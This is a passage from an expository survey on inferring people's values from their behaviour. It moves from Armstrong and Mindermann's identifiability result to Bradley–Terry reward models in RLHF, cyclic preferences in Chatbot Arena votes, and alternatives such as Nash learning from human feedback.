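| Every action she in fact takes gives 1 and every other action gives 0 | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

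The second pair always works. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then applies p. Then −p turns −R into the same behaviour that p produces from R. The third pair shows that any reward can fit, because a planner that ignores the reward works equally well with every reward. Watching her in new environments doesn't help, since the pairs predict the same behaviour there too.

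This matters for a machine that tries to serve her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that, however the machine acts, there is a possible reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Unless something rules out that reward function, the machine can't protect her from a loss that large.

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The paper's main result is that this doesn't work for inferring a person's values from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner p and a reward function R, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for p and R needs only two extra minus signs to become a program for −p and −R, so choosing the simplest pair can't distinguish a person's values from their exact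 opposite.

The third and fourth pairs are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. Any program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The third pair is hardly more complex than the behaviour, because it consists of a description of the behaviour and a reward of zero.

A realistic pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. If they are right, an observer who always prefers the simplest explanation may conclude that the woman has no values.

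The result also depends on the programming language. The true pair would be the simplest in a language that gave it a one-letter name, but someone would already have to know what she values to design that language.

### Are the missing assumptions available?

To get around the theorem, the observer needs an assumption that doesn't come from the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is that people don't systematically do what is worst for them, which rules out the second pair in the table.

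One could reply that such normative assumptions are easy to find. If a stranger pulls at a door marked "push", most people would conclude that he wants to go in and has misread the sign, not that he enjoys pulling at doors. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people often make the same judgements about each other, and infer from this that people must share some normative assumptions. An engineer could try to build these into the machine.

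This reply works against the strange pairs in the table, but much less well in the cases where economists disagree about welfare. The present-biased person may be too impatient or too anxious about the future, but neither reading makes her anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people don't always share the same judgements about behaviour. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, people disagreed about which choices between lotteries were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

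Another option is to ask people what they want. But speech is also behaviour, and an observer can infer a person's values from it only by assuming that she is sincere and knows what she wants. That assumption is reasonable for most questions, but less so for someone like Joe, whose answer about cake and fruit may depend on where he is when asked.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes to infer people's values from their other values and their beliefs. If a machine knows that Ben hates anchovies and sees him take a can of them, it can infer that he thought the can contained tuna. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, it can infer that she doesn't want the flu. The method could also cover things that people never get to choose. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his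 health can tell that he wouldn't want one there.

The proposal is a good way to extend what a machine already knows, but it doesn't solve the original problem because it assumes that people choose means that serve their ends. If Miriam wanted the flu and always chose means that defeated her ends, she would still get the vaccination.

### Estimating people's errors

Researchers can also build a specific model of human error into the inference. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) does this for attention. In its model, a driver plans as if only the objects she notices on the road existed. She tends to notice the ones that matter for her plan, but habit also affects what she notices. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for instance, may ignore ice.

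In a simple simulated world, a driver gains 100 points for reaching her destination and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Two patches of ice carry no penalty themselves but may make her slide into something. The best route avoids both. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice crosses one patch, and a driver with a strong habit crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. An observer who assumed that the second driver saw everything might conclude that she didn't much mind crashing.

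Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to infer each driver's habits from 125 trips. The inference worked well for traffic cones but less well for parked cars. A crash is so bad that drivers mostly notice parked cars whatever their habits, so their behaviour reveals little about the habit.

Because the same model of attention generated the behaviour, this test shows that the method can work if the model is correct, but not that the model describes real drivers. The observer also already knew the rewards. An observer who knows neither the rewards nor the habits can't tell whether a driver who crosses the ice failed to notice it or is just in a hurry.

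### Watching someone who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they don't yet know what they like. Someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before discovering she prefers thrillers. She sees how good each film is, but an observer sees only which films she picks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what the observer can infer from those choices.

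They first assume that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the total she has lost by not choosing the best option every time. Under this assumption, an observer can do well with the simple rule of predicting that the last thing she chose is the best. The total loss from following these predictions is at most one unit more than her own regret, where a unit is the most that a single choice can lose.

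But the observer may not learn how much she likes the other options. If she happens to choose thrillers from the start, she has no regret, and she behaves the same way whether she likes comedies almost as much or hates them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating her rewards, there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of choices.

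The observer can learn more if she is Boltzmann-rational and her beliefs about the options become accurate over time. She then keeps choosing comedies occasionally, and how often she does so shows how much she likes them. The observer can estimate her rewards by finding the ones that would produce the frequencies observed so far. So a person who keeps choosing inferior options can reveal more than one who stops. This works only because the Boltzmann formula specifies how the frequency of each choice depends on its value. The observer must also know β and fix the total of the rewards in advance, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the choice frequencies unchanged.

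### Mistaking engagement for preference

Online platforms infer people's preferences from what they click on and how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue that these inferences can be wrong even when a platform aims only to benefit its users. They model a user as having an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and measure her welfare by the deliberate side's preferences. Time spent on the platform doesn't show whether she keeps scrolling because her deliberate side values what she sees or because her impulsive side can't stop.

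Suppose a user watches ten videos on one feed, all worth her time, and thirty on another, of which only the first five are worth it. A platform that measures success by viewing time will rate the second feed three times as good, although on reflection she would prefer the first. Her behaviour need not contain any cycles, so a test of consistency might not reveal the problem.

The two-sided model is itself a normative assumption. It works well for a user who regrets her evening whenever she thinks about it, but less well for one whose regrets, like Joe's, depend on when she is asked.

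### Scores from pairwise judgements

Developers of language models also collect judgements directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

The standard reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the probability that a person prefers x to y is

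P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as strictly stronger than GARP, because it requires a consistent ranking and also restricts how often people make each choice. If raters prefer x to y by odds of two to one, and y to z by two to one, the formula requires them to prefer x to z by four to one, or 80 per cent of the time.

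Suppose that raters prefer x to y two times in three, y to z two times in three, and z to x two times in three. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this example to show that sometimes no scores fit. Under the formula, the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. The three differences around the cycle must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. But the odds are two to one each time, so the logarithms add up to 3 × 0.693, or about 2.08.

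A computer will still find the best-fitting scores. If raters compare every pair equally often, these are the scores that predict the right total number of wins for each answer. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall. Only equal scores predict this, so x, y and z all get the same score.

Applied to the majority choices x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x, the transitive core instead ranks no pair and leaves the three answers incomparable. Equal scores imply that the answers are equally good and that raters will split evenly on each pair, although they split two to one. An even split would produce the same scores, so a developer who looks only at the scores can't tell indifference from a cycle. If the answers are incomparable, the developer knows that these votes don't settle which is best and can look for other evidence.

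### When the scores reverse a majority

The Bradley–Terry scores can also mislead when there is no cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. In one version, raters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent, and B to C 88 per cent. The majority is right about every pair, but the fit ranks B first because B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons on average, while A wins only 60 per cent.

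*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that ranking answers by their Bradley–Terry scores is equivalent to using the Borda rule from voting theory, which here ranks them by their average share of wins. The core does not depend on the sizes of the majorities, which is an advantage here because it ranks A above B above C.

In Xing's explanation, the majorities vary because some differences are easier to notice than others. Raters may see at once that C is worse than B but have trouble seeing that it is worse than A. If they split evenly, the two answers may be equally good, or one may contain a subtle and dangerous error that most of them miss. Xing proves that votes alone can't separate how good the answers are, how closely raters attended to the difference, and biases such as a preference for a familiar format. This is the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

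A cycle may also appear only when a reward model's features distinguish the answers. In Dong and colleagues' example, a reward model that uses only one of two features can't distinguish x from z, so it has to give them the same score and can't fit the choices between them. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three answers, but no scores can fit the full cycle. In experiments with people's ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, more detailed representations lost less information but exposed more disagreement that no score could fit. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

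### How cyclic are the judgements?

The best data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. He split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part was 4.2 per cent of the total, measured by squared size, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where scores fully determined the odds. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

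This doesn't mean that 4.2 per cent of the models form cycles. Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that a cyclic part makes nontransitive preferences likely but not certain, because such preferences appear only when the cyclic part outweighs the part that scores can represent. In Xing's example with A, B and C, the log-odds have a cyclic part even though the majorities are transitive.

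Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied a much larger set of 1.8 million Arena votes and found that giving each model a single score underestimates how often the better of two closely related models wins. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7 per cent of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. For different versions of the same model, votes were as one-sided as the formula would predict if the gap between their scores were 37 per cent larger.

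Visitors called more ties between related models, but when they did choose, they chose more decisively. One explanation is that similar answers differ in only a few details, so the better one stands out more. Bakshi and colleagues point out that Xing's theory suggests the opposite, since raters should find similar answers harder to tell apart.

Stretching the gap between two scores never changes which model wins, so this kind of failure doesn't produce cycles among majorities, and the core would keep the full ranking. Bakshi and colleagues tried models that allow cycles, but these predicted new votes hardly any better. This evidence suggests that, for the Arena, cycles are at most a minor part of what scores fail to capture.

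The Arena results are averages over many visitors and questions, so they show little about whether any one person's judgements are consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time overall, 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that raters whose answers change over time may have no real attitude to the question, and that raters whose answers change with the wording may be forming a preference on the spot. If so, collecting more comparisons will give a more precise description of the raters' behaviour without revealing a preference.

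Developers also use language models in place of human raters, and the models can be inconsistent too. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three models as judges of long answers and reported cycles at rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. *ELSPR* (2025) suggests that such cycles arise when the differences between answers are too small for the judge to notice, or when each answer is best in a different respect. In the first case, the core might recover the hidden order, as it does for the coffee drinker who can't taste small differences in sugar, but in the second there may be no order to recover.

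### Training without a single score

Some researchers have developed methods that don't assume transitivity, mainly for theoretical reasons. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycles, and that under a random model of preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. But the Arena data suggest that real preferences are much more orderly than random ones.

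The best-known alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two players who each choose an answer and want raters to prefer it to the other's (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026). The aim is to find a way of choosing that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the example with A, B and C, this means always giving A, since majorities prefer it to both B and C. In the two-in-three cycle, it means giving x, y and z a third of the time each. Against an opponent who always gives x, for instance, this mixture wins half of the comparisons when it gives x, a third when it gives y and two thirds when it gives z, which averages one half.

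*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends a similar solution from voting theory, partly because standard training can fail to select an answer that majorities prefer to every other answer. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and tests the cyclic part on artificial data. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also starts from the objection that a single score can't represent cyclic preferences.

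These methods represent the votes more faithfully, but they don't show how the votes relate to anyone's welfare. The two-in-three cycle could come from raters whose rankings change from moment to moment, as Regenwetter and colleagues suggested for Tversky's participants, or from three equal groups with firm rankings, each with a different favourite. In the second case, a system that mixes the answers equally gives each person her favourite only a third of the time, while one with information about her group could always give it to her. *TASTE* (2026), a study of designers' ratings of computer-generated graphics, treats an unusually high rate of majority cycles as a possible sign of such groups. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the groups, and that raters would have to rank at least three answers at a time.
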